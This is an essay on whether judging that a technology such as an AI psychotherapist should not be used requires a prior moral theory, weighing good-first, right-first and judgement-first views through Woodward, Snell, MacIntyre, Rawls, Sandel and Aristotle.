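# Whether a moral theory is needed before judging that a technology should not be used, and what this means for AI and human purposes

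## What it means to need a moral theory first

Philosophers disagree about whether a person needs a moral theory before judging that a technology should not be used. Some hold that nobody can say which technologies to refuse without an account of what a good human life is. Others hold that people can know a particular use is wrong without such an account, and that moral theories must be tested against judgements of this kind. The dispute has become practical because AI systems can now do part of the work of a teacher, a judge or a therapist, and somebody has to decide whether they should.

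Suppose an AI psychotherapist's patients recover as often and as fully as the patients of competent human therapists, with no more harm and at much lower cost. Someone who knows this still says that nobody should use it. A friend asks what moral theory the objection rests on, and the objector has none to offer. Whether the objector must then withdraw the objection depends on what the friend was asking for.

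The case stipulates that the AI psychotherapist works, which keeps the moral question separate from the clinical one. Trials have brought this closer but have not established it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 106 participants, in which those with depression saw their symptoms fall by 51% on average. Kuta and colleagues (2026), testing another chatbot, found no significant difference between groups on depression or anxiety. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) gives the closest comparison with human therapists. It reports a nine-week trial that randomly assigned 263 adults to different arms of an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. In some arms a language model drafted the weekly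 written feedback, and in others human therapists wrote it. On a 68-point scale of social anxiety, average scores fell from about 40 to about 28 with AI feedback and to about 26 with human feedback. The difference was not statistically significant. But the trial stopped early, well short of its planned 480 participants, and its results could not rule out that AI feedback was worse by more than the margin the researchers had fixed in advance. A psychologist also read every AI reply before it was sent, and changed none, so the trial did not test AI feedback without human review.

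### The right, the good and considered judgement

The objector may have only part of what the friend wants. In *Concepts of Ethics and Their Application to AI*, Stahl (2021) separates four levels of ethical thought: the intuition that "this is wrong", the general rule that one should never do such things, the theory that explains why they are wrong, and metaethics, which is theorising about theories. The objector starts with an intuition and might be able to supply a rule, such as that nobody should leave a person in despair to the care of a machine. A moral theory goes further, giving a systematic account, from general principles, of what makes actions right or wrong. It would explain why the rule holds and what should give way when it conflicts with another, such as the rule against withholding help from people who need it.

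A theory of the good is an account of what is worth having or being, above all of what makes a human life go well. SMU's teaching guide *Kinds of Ethical Theories* gives pain as an example of something that would be bad even if there were no right or wrong. The right concerns what people must, may or must not do. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, says the two central questions of ethics are what it is to live a flourishing life and what we owe to others. In the therapist case, these questions can have different answers. A lonely man who confides only in the program may have a poorer life for it without wronging anybody, while a clinic that passes the program off as a human being wrongs its patients even if they all get better. Philosophers have long disputed how the good and the right are connected, and Korsgaard (2011), in *Good, theories of the*, remarks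 that the question of whether a happy life must also be a morally good one has occupied them since Plato.

Four families of moral theory come up again and again in arguments about technology.

Consequentialists hold that morality requires people to bring about the greatest good overall. The character of any consequentialist view therefore depends on what it counts as good, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011). If relief from distress is the only good, a consequentialist has little reason to object to a program that relieves it as well as a human therapist does and at a lower cost.

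*Deontological Ethics* (Alexander and Moore, 2024) describes deontology, from the Greek word for duty, as one of the theories of which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. Deontologists will ask whether the program deceives its patients or violates their rights, and they cannot tell that from a good recovery rate.

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, begins with the character a person should develop and the kind of life that expresses it. A virtue ethicist may worry less about any single session than about how sending troubled friends to a machine affects people's own patience and compassion.

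The natural law tradition, which comes from Thomas Aquinas, derives moral guidance from the goods that human nature is directed toward, such as friendship and knowledge. A natural law theorist would ask whether the program serves these goods or replaces them.

We still don't know how much weight to give the objector's bare verdict, which might be squeamishness. Philosophers who take such verdicts seriously usually restrict themselves to considered judgements, which are moral judgements that a person makes calmly, knowing the relevant facts and without a personal stake distorting them. The term is John Rawls's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists its conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. The condition about personal stakes is hard to meet here. *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in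 Psychotherapy* (Kuang, Pope and Zhang, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practising American therapists, whose acceptance of AI tools depended on keeping their professional role intact as well as on technical oversight. Therapists know the work better than almost anyone, but they also stand to lose it, and a company selling the program has the opposite stake. Even someone who meets all the conditions can be badly mistaken.

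### Four things "needed" can mean

The friend may be asking how the objector can *know*, without a theory, that using the program is wrong. Much ordinary moral knowledge seems not to require one. Hooker, in *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, imagines a bystander who sees an old woman about to step backwards into a pothole. The bystander warns her without considering pushing her in or stopping to formulate a principle. Hooker allows that principles may still lie behind the decision, as settled sensitivities to harm or to rights that the person does not put into words. This example may not apply to the AI psychotherapist, for two reasons. In Hooker's quick decisions, every consideration supports the same choice or one plainly outweighs the rest, whereas the great deal of suffering that the AI psychotherapist relieves counts in its favour. The case is also unfamiliar,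 unlike Hooker's everyday ones.

Or the friend may be asking for a justification. A person can know something without being able to show it. *Moral Theory* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the comparison with people who argue well and spot bad arguments without having learned any rules of inference. Suppose the objector replies that a person in distress needs somebody who cares. The friend can ask why caring matters if the patient recovers just as well. Any answer will be more general than the case, and the friend can ask "why?" again. Hooker thinks that such questions, pushed far enough, lead to moral theory. The disagreement is over how many of them a person has to answer. If one honest reason is enough, the objector has already justified the verdict, but if a reason counts only when a principle supports it and a theory supports the principle, the objector still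 has most of the justification to give.

A different demand arises when the objector wants to settle the matter with people who disagree, or to bind them by law. In *Technologists & Ethicists*, Anderson argues that individuals can and should refuse technologies they think bad, whatever everyone else is doing, but that public policy needs a "singular, commonly-plausible ethic of technology", legitimised very broadly. Anderson has a point, because a ban, unlike a private refusal, also stops a neighbour who wants the program and may have no other help. But it does not follow that a shared theory is the way to get agreement. Legislators can vote for the same ban for quite different reasons, and if moral philosophy is "a cacophony of conflicting voices", as Anderson also says, asking everybody for their theory could turn one disagreement into several.

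Lastly, people may need a theory to guide them in new cases. Someone can reach a verdict on the psychotherapist and still not know what to think of a program that consoles the bereaved, or one that settles quarrels between spouses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium gives generative AI as an example of a subject on which a person may have had no prior judgements. A principle drawn from other cases then gives that person a starting point, though they can still reject the principle if its result in the new case looks wrong.

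Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others without contradiction. The objector might claim to know that the program is wrong and to have explained why, but be unwilling to ask for a law before having more to offer the patients who want the program, and have no idea what to say about the bereaved. For the objector, theory is unnecessary for knowledge and justification but necessary for law and new cases. A legislator might hold nearly the reverse, doubting that anyone can know the program is wrong without a worked-out theory but thinking that a fair vote settles the law well enough without one. Showing that a law needs a theory would count against the legislator's view, but it would not show that the objector lacks knowledge.

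### Bad, worse and forbidden

How much theory the objector needs also depends on what the verdict is and what it is about. Tawney (2026), in *Algorithm, Interface, and AI*, observes that people often answer complaints about children using a chatbot as a therapist by saying that AI also helps to read MRI scans. Both remarks may be true, because they concern different uses. Tawney distinguishes the algorithm, which processes the data, from the interface through which a person deals with it. The objector is complaining about a conversational program used as a therapist, not about neural networks.

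One might first say that that use is *bad*. This judgment requires some standard of what is good in help or in human company, though perhaps only a rough one. Martin (2026), in *"Can AI Replace My Therapist?" Is the Wrong Question*, says people should ask what counts as good psychological help before asking whether a machine can supply it.

Saying that the program is *worse* requires naming the alternative. The objector may think it worse than a human therapist but much better than a waiting list, and for a patient in a town with no therapist, the comparison with the waiting list is the one that matters. Some comparisons need very little theory. Two people with quite different ideas of a good life might both prefer a listener who cares, if the cost and results were equal. When the options differ in several ways, such as cost, reach and companionship, somebody has to weigh these against each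 other, and Tasioulas doubts that there is always a single best answer. A bad option may still be the best one available, so showing that the program is bad does not show that it is worse than the alternatives. Philosophers also dispute how "good", "better" and "bad" are related, and *Value Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a part on this question.

Saying that the law should *prohibit* the program is a still stronger claim. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. A case for prohibition needs a view of when the state may stop adults from doing what they want, and of what happens to the people who then go without. Someone can think a practice bad and still oppose banning it, as most people do with gossip, or support a ban without thinking the practice bad in itself, perhaps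 because regulators cannot yet reliably tell safe programs from dangerous ones. Prohibition may therefore demand more from a theory of the right than from a theory of the good.

### Three views of what comes first

On the *good-first view*, people need a theory of the good before any moral rule can guide choices about technology. On the *right-first view*, principles of right, such as rights or respect for persons, can limit technology without a full theory of the good. On the *judgement-first view*, people can know that particular moral judgements are correct, and act on them, before any theory explains them.

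A person who holds the good-first view will respond to the objector by asking what therapy is for and, more basically, what a human life is for. The magazine Comment raised the same worry in 2026 when it asked a panel whether anyone can build AI that serves human flourishing without agreement on what a human being is. A right-first philosopher will ask instead whether the patients knew what they were talking to and agreed to it. Someone who takes the judgement-first view will check whether the objector's verdict survives a calm look at the facts and, if it does, will accept it for now. These positions do not correspond exactly to the four senses of "needed". Someone can think that moral knowledge starts with judgements and still think that a legislature should wait for principles.

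### Why better machines change the argument

Many objections to AI therapists are about how well they do the job. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which chatbots showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt cognitive behavioural techniques to the individual user. Objecting to AI therapists because of that difficulty is a *performance objection*, which disappears once the AI does the task well enough. A *principle objection* remains however well the AI does the task. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardlan and Gavazzi, 2026), a work group's report for a division of the American Psychological Association, observes that a model may hold the complete record of a patient's sessions and yet have "nothing at stake" in how things turn out, which better technique would not change.

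Tasioulas illustrates the contrast with two cases. In cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, and few patients would mind if an accurate diagnosis came from a machine. In criminal sentencing, Tasioulas argues, replacing a human judge with a less biased robot would still sacrifice the reciprocity between fellow citizens on which the rule of law depends. This objection to the robot judge would therefore remain however good its sentences were, whereas an objection to the diagnostic tool would lapse once the tool was accurate.

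As AI systems improve, objections to their performance gradually lose force, and the remaining objections concern the purpose of a role and what the people in it owe one another. The Swedish trial is a small example. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that about three in four participants expected to do better with a human. The results gave that expectation little support. Anyone who opposed AI feedback only because they thought patients would do much worse with it now has a weaker case, though Carlbring, who led the study, stresses that it did not show that AI can replace psychologists.

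It is not always clear whether an objection to a technology depends on how well the technology works. Cooper and colleagues also conclude that AI cannot replace the human relationships on which psychotherapy depends. A future trial could prove them wrong if they mean that patients recover because of those relationships, but not if they mean that the relationship is part of what psychotherapy is. One could ask whether they would drop the objection if a program did as well as a human therapist, but this assumes a way to measure how well it did. A lower score for social anxiety shows success if the point of treatment is to reduce anxiety, but may not if the point is to help a person trust other people again. So someone who grants that an AI psychotherapist works has already taken a view of what therapy is for, and the objector can reasonably ask what theory that view rests on.

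## The argument that a theory of the good must come first

Anyone who calls a technology harmful must have some idea of what it harms, and anyone who calls it progress must have some idea of where people ought to be going. The good-first view is based on this observation. Woodward's *Technological Innovation and Natural Law* applies it to whole societies and concludes that nobody can morally assess a proposed innovation without reviving natural law.

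1. A society deciding whether to adopt a technology has to judge whether the technology would make it better or worse as a whole.
2. It usually gets one attempt, because it can neither foresee most of the effects nor undo them.
3. Deontologists and consequentialists, at least of the usual kinds, end up asking people to respect one another's differences, which leaves open what makes a society better.
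4. Only an objective list of human goods can settle that.
5. Natural law supplies the list.

### Wicked problems and the missing standard

Woodward begins with Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's 1973 argument that social problems are "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems engineers are used to. People disagree about what counts as a social problem and what would count as solving it. A social problem's causes and effects have no clear boundary, and each attempt at a solution changes society permanently, so it can't be tried again under the same conditions. Woodward calls these features value-relativity, unboundedness and unrepeatability, and thinks the decision to adopt a technology has all three. For example, once employers and banks assume that everybody has a telephone, a person can hardly do without one.

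"No going back" is a little too strong, since many countries have withdrawn leaded petrol and asbestos, though slowly and at great cost. Woodward needs only the weaker claim that mistakes are hard to reverse. The more important difficulty is value-relativity. Woodward borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship at sea, but adds that they cannot agree whether it is a pleasure yacht or a freighter.

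Woodward thinks neither of the leading moral theories, deontology and consequentialism, can tell a town whether it would be better with more screens and fewer clubs. A deontologist asks people to respect each other's autonomous wills, and a consequentialist who thinks happiness is whatever makes each person happy must let each person define it. Woodward also argues that a good society needs more than mutual respect, because courts, public utilities, schools and even sport depend on widely shared objectives. They do, but those objectives can be quite narrow. People who share a water supply have to agree that it should be clean, even if they disagree about God, marriage and the purpose of life.

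The charge also doesn't apply to some theories in both families. A consequentialist can count knowledge and friendship as goods whether or not anybody enjoys them, which makes for a list as objective as Woodward's. Kant thought that people have duties to help others and to develop their own talents, which go well beyond leaving others alone. Woodward allows for this by aiming the criticism at "mainstream versions" of the theories. But then the argument supports having some objective account of the good, and natural law is only one candidate. Brey offers another in *The Strategic Role of Technology in a Good Society*, which judges technologies by their contribution to well-being and justice and treats freedom, democracy and sustainability as necessary means to these.

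People who don't follow Aquinas can also think that theory comes first. *Ethical principles for assessing new technologies* (2019) starts from the liberal presumption that people may invent what they like unless it harms others. It then sets three tests: whether a technology serves some human good, whether it allows people to develop their capabilities, and whether its effects are fair. It concludes that people can turn to particular technologies "only when we have settled these foundational questions". But the tests work separately. A person could object that a face-recognition system discriminates against one group without having settled what happiness is or which human capabilities matter most. If so, people can sometimes judge a particular technology while most of the foundational questions remain in dispute.

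### Four groups of goods and three tiers of innovation

Woodward works with Aquinas's version of natural law, and takes human nature to be the set of capacities that make a being human and whose joint exercise makes a human life go well. The basic goods are what these capacities aim at, or what they need in order to work. Woodward sorts them into four groups:

- biotic goods, which are life, health and safety;
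- animal goods, which are reproduction and the care of the young;
- rational goods, which are kinds of knowledge, especially knowledge of God;
- communal goods, which belong to life in society with others.

All of them are common goods, meaning they benefit a person and that person's society together. Woodward does not try to defend each item.

The questions people should ask about a technology depend on how deeply it affects these goods. A mild innovation makes an activity faster or more efficient. A moderate one delivers the result without the activity, and a radical one removes the need for the result. In logging, a more powerful saw is a mild innovation, and a self-driving robotic saw would be a moderate one. Heated exoskeletons that removed the need for shelter would be a radical one.

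The tier can depend on how one describes the activity. Woodward notices this with the printing press, which ended copying by hand but not the reproduction of texts. Similarly, the AI psychotherapist speeds up the activity if the activity is getting relief from distress, but replaces it if the activity is confiding in another person. Woodward would say that it replaces something, and includes psychotherapy among the activities that people should not automate because they are good in themselves. But someone who disagrees about what therapy is for will also disagree about the tier, so the classification cannot settle the argument.

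Smartphones are Woodward's main example of a mild innovation. They give people quicker access to expert information and to friends far away. But Woodward quotes the writer Andrew Sullivan, who found that after a couple of pages of a book "my fingers twitched for a keyboard". Woodward also cites two 2017 studies as evidence that phones distract their users and weaken their thinking and their dealings with other people. He concludes that smartphones probably hinder their users' flourishing more than they help it. If that is right, natural law counts against their spread, although the details may vary between cultures.

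The goods on the two sides of the smartphone verdict come from the same groups, with information weighed against concentrated learning and distant friends against present ones. Aquinas's list can remind people to consider both sides, but it provides no way to compare a call to a sister abroad with an undistracted hour with a neighbour. Woodward has to weigh them by judgement, with help from a handful of studies. Yet Woodward sets virtue ethics aside because its adherents offer no procedure for deciding particular cases, and the smartphone verdict doesn't come from a procedure either. Brey also assesses the smartphone by going through the components of well-being, but thinks that redesigning it is a more plausible outcome than giving it up. If designers did make a phone that didn't distract its users, Woodward's objection would lose most of its force too.

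Woodward recommends that a flourishing society treat mild innovations in general as guilty until proven innocent. People who already have a good give up little by declining a faster route to it, and they may avoid losing something else. This advice is sensible for people who have the good, but less useful in a town where people in distress have nobody to talk to. Woodward accepts that the calculation changes when a society is not flourishing.

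Radical innovations pose a special problem because they would alter the human nature that supplies the standard. Woodward falls back on goods that any person would need, human or not, such as friendship and union with God. Enhanced beings might attain these goods better than we can, and Woodward says that only Christian theology can settle whether they would. Woodward finds the answer in the belief that God took on human nature in Christ, with all its weakness. On this view, people's limits and vulnerabilities help them depend on God's grace, so removing them might do harm. Woodward therefore asks the reader to accept much more theory at each tier. Most people can agree that concentration and friendship matter, but far fewer will accept the doctrine of the incarnation as a premise for policy on gene editing.

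### The umpire who does not know the game

Woodward rejects two families of moral theory. R. J. Snell, in The New Atlantis' *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (2024), criticises the more general hope that people can assess technology by reasoning well, without first committing themselves to a view of the good. He directs this criticism at Brendan McCord, a technology entrepreneur who founded a nonprofit to bring philosophy to people who build AI. McCord's manifesto, Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, proposes a "third way" between those who fear that AI will destroy humanity and those who want to build it as fast as possible, in which reason would "act as an umpire among the various competing views".

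Snell replies that an umpire who understood only the physics of a moving ball would be useless, because an umpire has to know what the game is for and think it worth playing. Calculative reasoning can find the best means to a goal and show that someone's beliefs contradict each other, but it cannot show which goals are worth having. To judge that, people need what Aquinas called prudence, or practical reason, and a prudent person must already have an account of the human good. Snell says this account must be "thick", meaning that it describes what human beings are and what their lives are for. A thin account would contain only procedures, or things that people of every outlook could accept. Snell concludes that no argument about the benefits and harms of AI can be neutral, because every such argument relies on some thick notion of the good.

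This is not quite fair to McCord, whose manifesto has more content than Snell finds in it. McCord worries about a loss of freedom, lower expectations of human excellence and the disappearance of ordinary purpose, objects to reducing morality to a single measure, and wants AI to strengthen people's independence of mind. A neutral umpire would have no such preferences. But Snell is partly right, because McCord's conclusions depend on these commitments and the image of the umpire does nothing to justify them. In a later paper, *AI: Standing at the Crossroads*, McCord argues that the West's rival visions of the good life, from Bronze Age heroism to biblical piety, overlap in affirming "the individual's sovereignty in pursuing excellence". If they do overlap in this way, people could share a standard without sharing a whole theory. But a Homeric warrior and a devout parent mean very different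 things by excellence, and the parent may not think that the individual is sovereign at all.

### MacIntyre on the lost human end

Snell's account of what went wrong comes from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). According to MacIntyre, ethics in the Aristotelian tradition had three parts: a description of people as they are, a description of people as they could be if they fulfilled their nature, and the rules and virtues that would take them from the first condition to the second. The Greek word for this fulfilment, or end, is *telos*. Teaching people temperance was then a bit like prescribing exercise, which makes sense because everyone involved has some idea of health.

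Later Protestant and Jansenist theologians held that since the Fall human reason could no longer grasp the true human end, and the new scientists stopped looking for ends in nature. This left moral rules and human nature as it is, without the end that had connected them. Philosophers from Hume to Kierkegaard tried to reconnect them. Hume based morality on the passions, Kant on reason, and Kierkegaard on a fundamental choice that no further reason could support. MacIntyre thinks that all of them were bound to fail, because the rules had existed to correct human nature as it is, and one cannot derive rules from the inclinations they are meant to correct. Hume saw the problem in the case of promises. If people should keep promises only because it serves their long-term interests, they seem to have no reason to keep one when it doesn't serve those interests and breaking it will have no other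 bad effects.

The human end would also answer the objection many philosophers raise, that nobody can validly infer what ought to be from what is. MacIntyre gives an example from the logician A. N. Prior: from the fact that a man is a sea-captain, it follows that he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do. The word "captain" implies a purpose and standards. In the older tradition "human being" did too, and facts about what human beings are could show how they ought to live only because of that purpose.

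If MacIntyre's history is right, one way of justifying morality broke down, but it is less clear that people then stopped knowing right from wrong. MacIntyre remarks that philosophers who disagreed about the foundations of morality agreed to a surprising degree about its content. Justice and promise-keeping were as inviolable for Hume as for Kant. MacIntyre explains this by their shared Christian past, and a defender of the good-first view could add that such an inheritance doesn't cover new cases. People have had thousands of years to learn about promises, but they have inherited no rule about machines that console the bereaved. That seems a good reason to want a theory for unfamiliar cases, but it does not show that Hume had to identify the purpose of human life before he could know that he should keep his word.

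MacIntyre's own condemnation of Stalinism similarly preceded his moral theory, by about a quarter of a century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* recounts that in the late 1950s, as a Marxist, he began looking for an ethics that could justify the moral condemnation of Stalinism, and that the search eventually led him to Aristotle. In Church Life Journal's *On Having Survived the Academic Moral Philosophy of the 20th Century*, he says that he was already 55 when he discovered that he had become a "Thomistic Aristotelian", a follower of Aristotle as Aquinas read him. MacIntyre could answer that a belief adopted later can justify one held earlier. But it would be strange to say that he was not entitled to condemn Stalinism until the 1980s.

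### Whether a divided society could refuse anything

Woodward and Snell each concede a point that opponents will use against them. Woodward says the paper will not respond to critics of natural law. Snell admits that some people, "perhaps many", will find Aristotle's tradition false, outdated or incoherent, but says this does not challenge the argument.

The argument began as a way to restrain technology, but it may not be useful for that. If a society can refuse a technology only after it has settled what a good human life is, modern societies can't refuse any, because they haven't settled this and show no sign of doing so. Companies would sell the technologies without waiting for agreement, so in practice the market would decide whether they are used.

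Woodward claims that natural law "dissolves" value-relativity by providing objective standards. But value-relativity was a problem because people contest the values, and they can contest objective ones too. Even if Aquinas was right about every basic good, people who mistakenly reject his list could still vote. Woodward partly admits this by calling natural law a "high-risk/high-gain" framework that may bring interminable disagreement, and recommends "the hard work of rational debate in the public square".

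Woodward also offers a fallback for societies that cannot wait for the debate to end. Any group of people who want to live a common life, even a single family, can adopt its own rules about technology, such as keeping phones out of the house. This gives some people a degree of control, though Woodward concedes that economic and social pressure from outside may overwhelm them. A family's rules also can't do much about a technology that applies to everyone, such as an AI judge that hears all court cases.

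A better reply is that needing a theory of the good doesn't mean everyone needs the same one. Snell's position seems to allow this, since Snell would accept a rival tradition as long as it had content of its own. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian might all reject the same machine, each on the basis of their own theory. Withdrawing leaded petrol required only a little agreement about the good, because lead damages children's brains and hardly anyone's account of a good life leaves out health. The overlap between theories may be quite wide for mild innovations, but it will be narrowest for radical ones, where Woodward's own case depends on Christian doctrine.

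This answers the charge of paralysis, but it undercuts Woodward's view that the lack of a shared framework is the problem. If people with different theories can refuse a technology together, a society doesn't need a shared framework. Woodward can still claim that each voter needs a theory of the good to vote properly, but doesn't quite keep to that claim. In arguing that tolerance has limits, Woodward says that "surely" some uses of technology are too devastating to tolerate, but cites no basic good in support, and the reader will probably agree without one.

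### Having a vision and having a theory

Snell ends by saying that human beings live by a vision of what is good "whether we know it or not". That may well be true, but a theory of the good is an account, and people cannot give an account that they do not know they have. A grandmother might, for example, ban phones at the dinner table because she thinks that meals are for talking to each other, and she will say so if asked. This is a substantive view about what is good, but she has no list of the basic goods and no opinion on whether human nature is their source. Snell is right that her rule is not neutral, but it does not follow that she needed a theory before she could make it, or that having one would help her make better rules about dinner.

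Aristotelians have reason to doubt that a theory of the good must come first. Vokey (2001), in *MacIntyre and the Catch-22 of Aristotelian Moral Education*, describes a circle that MacIntyre finds in their view of how people become good. People learn virtue by acting as a virtuous person would, but they must already have the virtues to judge what that person would do. Vokey argues that MacIntyre does not escape the circle. Even if there is a way out, reading a correct theory of the good is unlikely to be enough to make someone good, because a reader without some moral training could not apply it. Good upbringing and practice would have to come before the theory, or at least alongside it. Tasioulas likewise calls ethics "first and foremost" a domain of ordinary human thought.

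A defender of the good-first view can fall back on a more modest claim, that ordinary visions of the good may be adequate in familiar situations, such as dinner, but not in new ones. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities* argues that common sense was once enough to tell meaningful work and study from meaningless work and study, but that it becomes harder to apply as AI takes over more of these activities, so philosophy has to help.

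A deeper worry is that a technology may change people's idea of the good. Sentesy argues in *How Technology Changes Our Idea of the Good* that people do not judge a device neutrally, because the civilisation that produces it also teaches them to value what it does. The culture that produced cameras came to value taking innumerable photographs. Similarly, people who have grown up with AI companions may judge them by an idea of friendship learned partly from the companions. They might need a theory of the good to notice that the idea of friendship had changed.

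But theorists grow up with the same devices, and could build the change into their theories. Woodward's appeal to human nature has an advantage over a list of whatever people happen to value, since the capacities for friendship and thought presumably change much more slowly than tastes do. People could use a theory of this kind to correct a judgement that habit had distorted, but they would have to make the judgement first, so they would not need the theory in order to judge.

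### The right-first alternative

Other philosophers think that a society can rule out some technologies without deciding how people should live. The leading modern source for this view is Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999). Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, race, religion or aims in life, an imaginary situation he calls the original position. He argues that they would choose equal liberty, and would accept economic and social inequalities only if these were in everyone's interests. These principles limit what can count as a good. If some people enjoy seeing others less free, Rawls gives their pleasure no value, while a utilitarian has to add it to the total, even if other considerations outweigh it.

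Rawls argues for the priority of the right over the good. In a review of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) points out that this phrase covers two claims. The first is that certain individual rights outweigh the common good, and the second is that people can justify principles of justice without relying on any particular conception of the good life. Someone who holds the good-first view could accept that rights sometimes outweigh the common good, provided that a theory of the good explained why, so the dispute is about the second claim.

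Rawls also relies on an account of the good. People in the original position would have no reason to prefer one principle to another if they wanted nothing, so he gives them what he calls a thin theory of the good. On this theory, they want certain primary goods whatever else they want. These include liberty, opportunity, income and wealth, and self-respect is perhaps the most important. A full theory, which covers the worth of persons and activities, comes later and takes the principles of justice as given. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), Rawls rejects as a misunderstanding the idea that a liberal view can use only instrumental ideas of the good. He and Woodward therefore agree that some account of the good has to come early, but disagree about how much it must contain.

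Even a thin theory can exclude a technology. If a city installed cameras to identify everyone who entered a mosque, a union hall or a party office, Rawls would object even if crime fell and most residents were delighted, because their satisfaction could not justify the loss of equal liberty. He would not need to show that religion or politics belongs to a good life, only that people who did not know whether they would turn out to be Muslims or trade unionists would refuse the risk. Brey applies Rawls's principles to the distribution of technology. An electric toothbrush hardly affects anyone's opportunities, but a robot useful only on large farms may drive small farmers out of business and replace labourers. Brey thinks it unjust to put resources into developing such a robot if nobody considers the interests of those farmers and labourers.

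A Kantian can derive a prohibition more directly, from the principle that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Suppose a lender's AI system works out when each customer is loneliest and least able to resist a loan, and offers one then. The lender is using the customers' weakness to get around their judgement. A Kantian can condemn this without saying whether thrift is a virtue or whether the customers would be happier with the things they buy. Making the system more accurate would make the wrong worse, so this is a principle objection in the full sense.

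Woodward would probably answer that these are the easy cases, because each has a victim. Smartphones are a harder case. Suppose everybody chose their own phone, nobody lied to them, and they are as free as before, but they have gradually stopped talking to the people next to them. The Kantian and the follower of Rawls may find no violated right here. Yet something seems to have gone wrong, and Woodward can say what it is. This strongly supports the good-first view but does not settle the matter because, as Sandel explains, Rawls excludes appeals to a particular conception of the good only when citizens are deciding constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. On most questions about phones, they could vote according to what they think makes life better. But then their ideas of the good, not the principles of right, would decide what to do about a large class of technologies.

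Woodward could also ask whether the thin theory assumes more about the good than it appears to. Rawls assumes that, other things being equal, rational people prefer more wealth and wider liberty to less. Woodward admires the Christian monastic tradition, whose members submit to a strict rule and think themselves freer for it. A list of primary goods that begins with liberty and wealth may suit them less well than it suits a merchant. Rawls knew of this worry, and regards the charge that his view is arbitrarily biased towards individualism as a misunderstanding. He can reply that a monk loses nothing by having a liberty he can give up, and would lose a great deal if the state decided which monastery he joined.

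In *Political Liberalism* Rawls gives a more practical reason for putting the right first. Citizens of modern democracies hold many reasonable religious and moral outlooks, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* calls an "effectively permanent" condition, so they should look for principles of justice that all of them could accept. This is the objection from pluralism again, now used to support the right-first view. Sandel replies that people disagree about justice just as they disagree about the good, for example over taxation, immigration, hate speech and capital punishment. A follower of Rawls may say that people share the principles and disagree only about how to apply them, but libertarians reject Rawls's principle of distribution itself. In the camera case, too, some residents would say that the system protects their right to safety. It is hard to see why disagreement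 should rule out theories of the good as guides for a society but not theories of justice.

Sandel's most telling example is the 1858 debate over slavery. Stephen Douglas argued that the national government should take no position on whether slavery was wrong and should let each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln replied that this made sense only to someone who saw nothing wrong with slavery. Sandel argues that if political argument may draw only on ideas already present in the public culture, a follower of Rawls would have had trouble explaining in 1858 why Lincoln was right, because American law and custom accommodated slavery. Many abolitionists had no such trouble, since they thought slavery was a sin. Sandel concludes that citizens cannot set aside their moral and religious convictions on grave questions. But the example works only because readers are certain that slavery was wrong before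 they decide whether Sandel or Rawls has the better theory. If either theory implied that Douglas was right, they would reject it. Rawls would accept this, since he too tests his principles against our considered judgements.

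## The argument that moral judgement can come before theory

People can use a particular moral judgement to test a theory, as when they reject a theory of justice because it implies that Stephen Douglas was right about slavery. Tasioulas does the same with the theory that the right action is whichever one most satisfies people's preferences, which he suspects many leading people in AI take for granted. That theory seems to allow the Romans to feed a few Christians to the lions if enough spectators want to watch. Tasioulas doesn't need a rival theory to make this objection, because readers are surer that feeding people to lions is wrong than they are that the theory is right.

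The judgement-first view is easy to accept about lions and slavery, which hardly anybody now defends. It is harder to accept about AI psychotherapists, because thoughtful people disagree about them and nobody has lived with one for long. Aristotle, Bernard Williams, Jonathan Dancy, Amartya Sen and Hans Jonas each give a reason to think that judgement can come first in the harder cases too, although Aristotle and Jonas also wanted an account of the good.

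### An eye for particulars

Practical wisdom is Aristotle's term for the ability to see what to do in a particular case. He argues that it matters because every action is done at a particular time to particular people, so general knowledge is no help unless a person can recognise what it applies to. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he gives the example of a man who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light. This man won't make anybody healthy, and someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome is more likely to. People learn to recognise particulars through long experience, which is why Aristotle thinks the young can be good at geometry but not practically wise. He concludes that we should attend to the "undemonstrated sayings and opinions" of experienced people as much as to demonstrations, because experience has taught them to see correctly.

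Suppose a hospital buys a program that gives patients their test results in a warm, unhurried voice. A nurse who has sat with hundreds of dying people says the hospital should not use it to tell anyone that they are dying. The managers already accept the general rule that staff should break bad news kindly, but the nurse knows from experience what kindness requires when a frightened patient keeps asking the same question. On Aristotle's view, the managers should listen to her even if she cannot explain her judgement much further. However, her experience is of dying people, not of the program, which could keep answering that question without getting tired. If she saw that it comforted people, she would have to reconsider.

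In *Reason v. Rule* (September 2026), John Ganz uses Aristotle to argue about AI in general. He contrasts practical wisdom with *techne*, or technique, which he describes as fixed procedures for making things. He thinks AI is technique turned into a thing, so it cannot deliberate or know how to accomplish anything good for human beings. In matters of taste, for example, simplicity is often a mark of elegance, but a designer who applies it as a rule may produce something bland. Ganz wants communities to decide together how to use AI, and says that "it's creating ugly things" is a better reason than it sounds.

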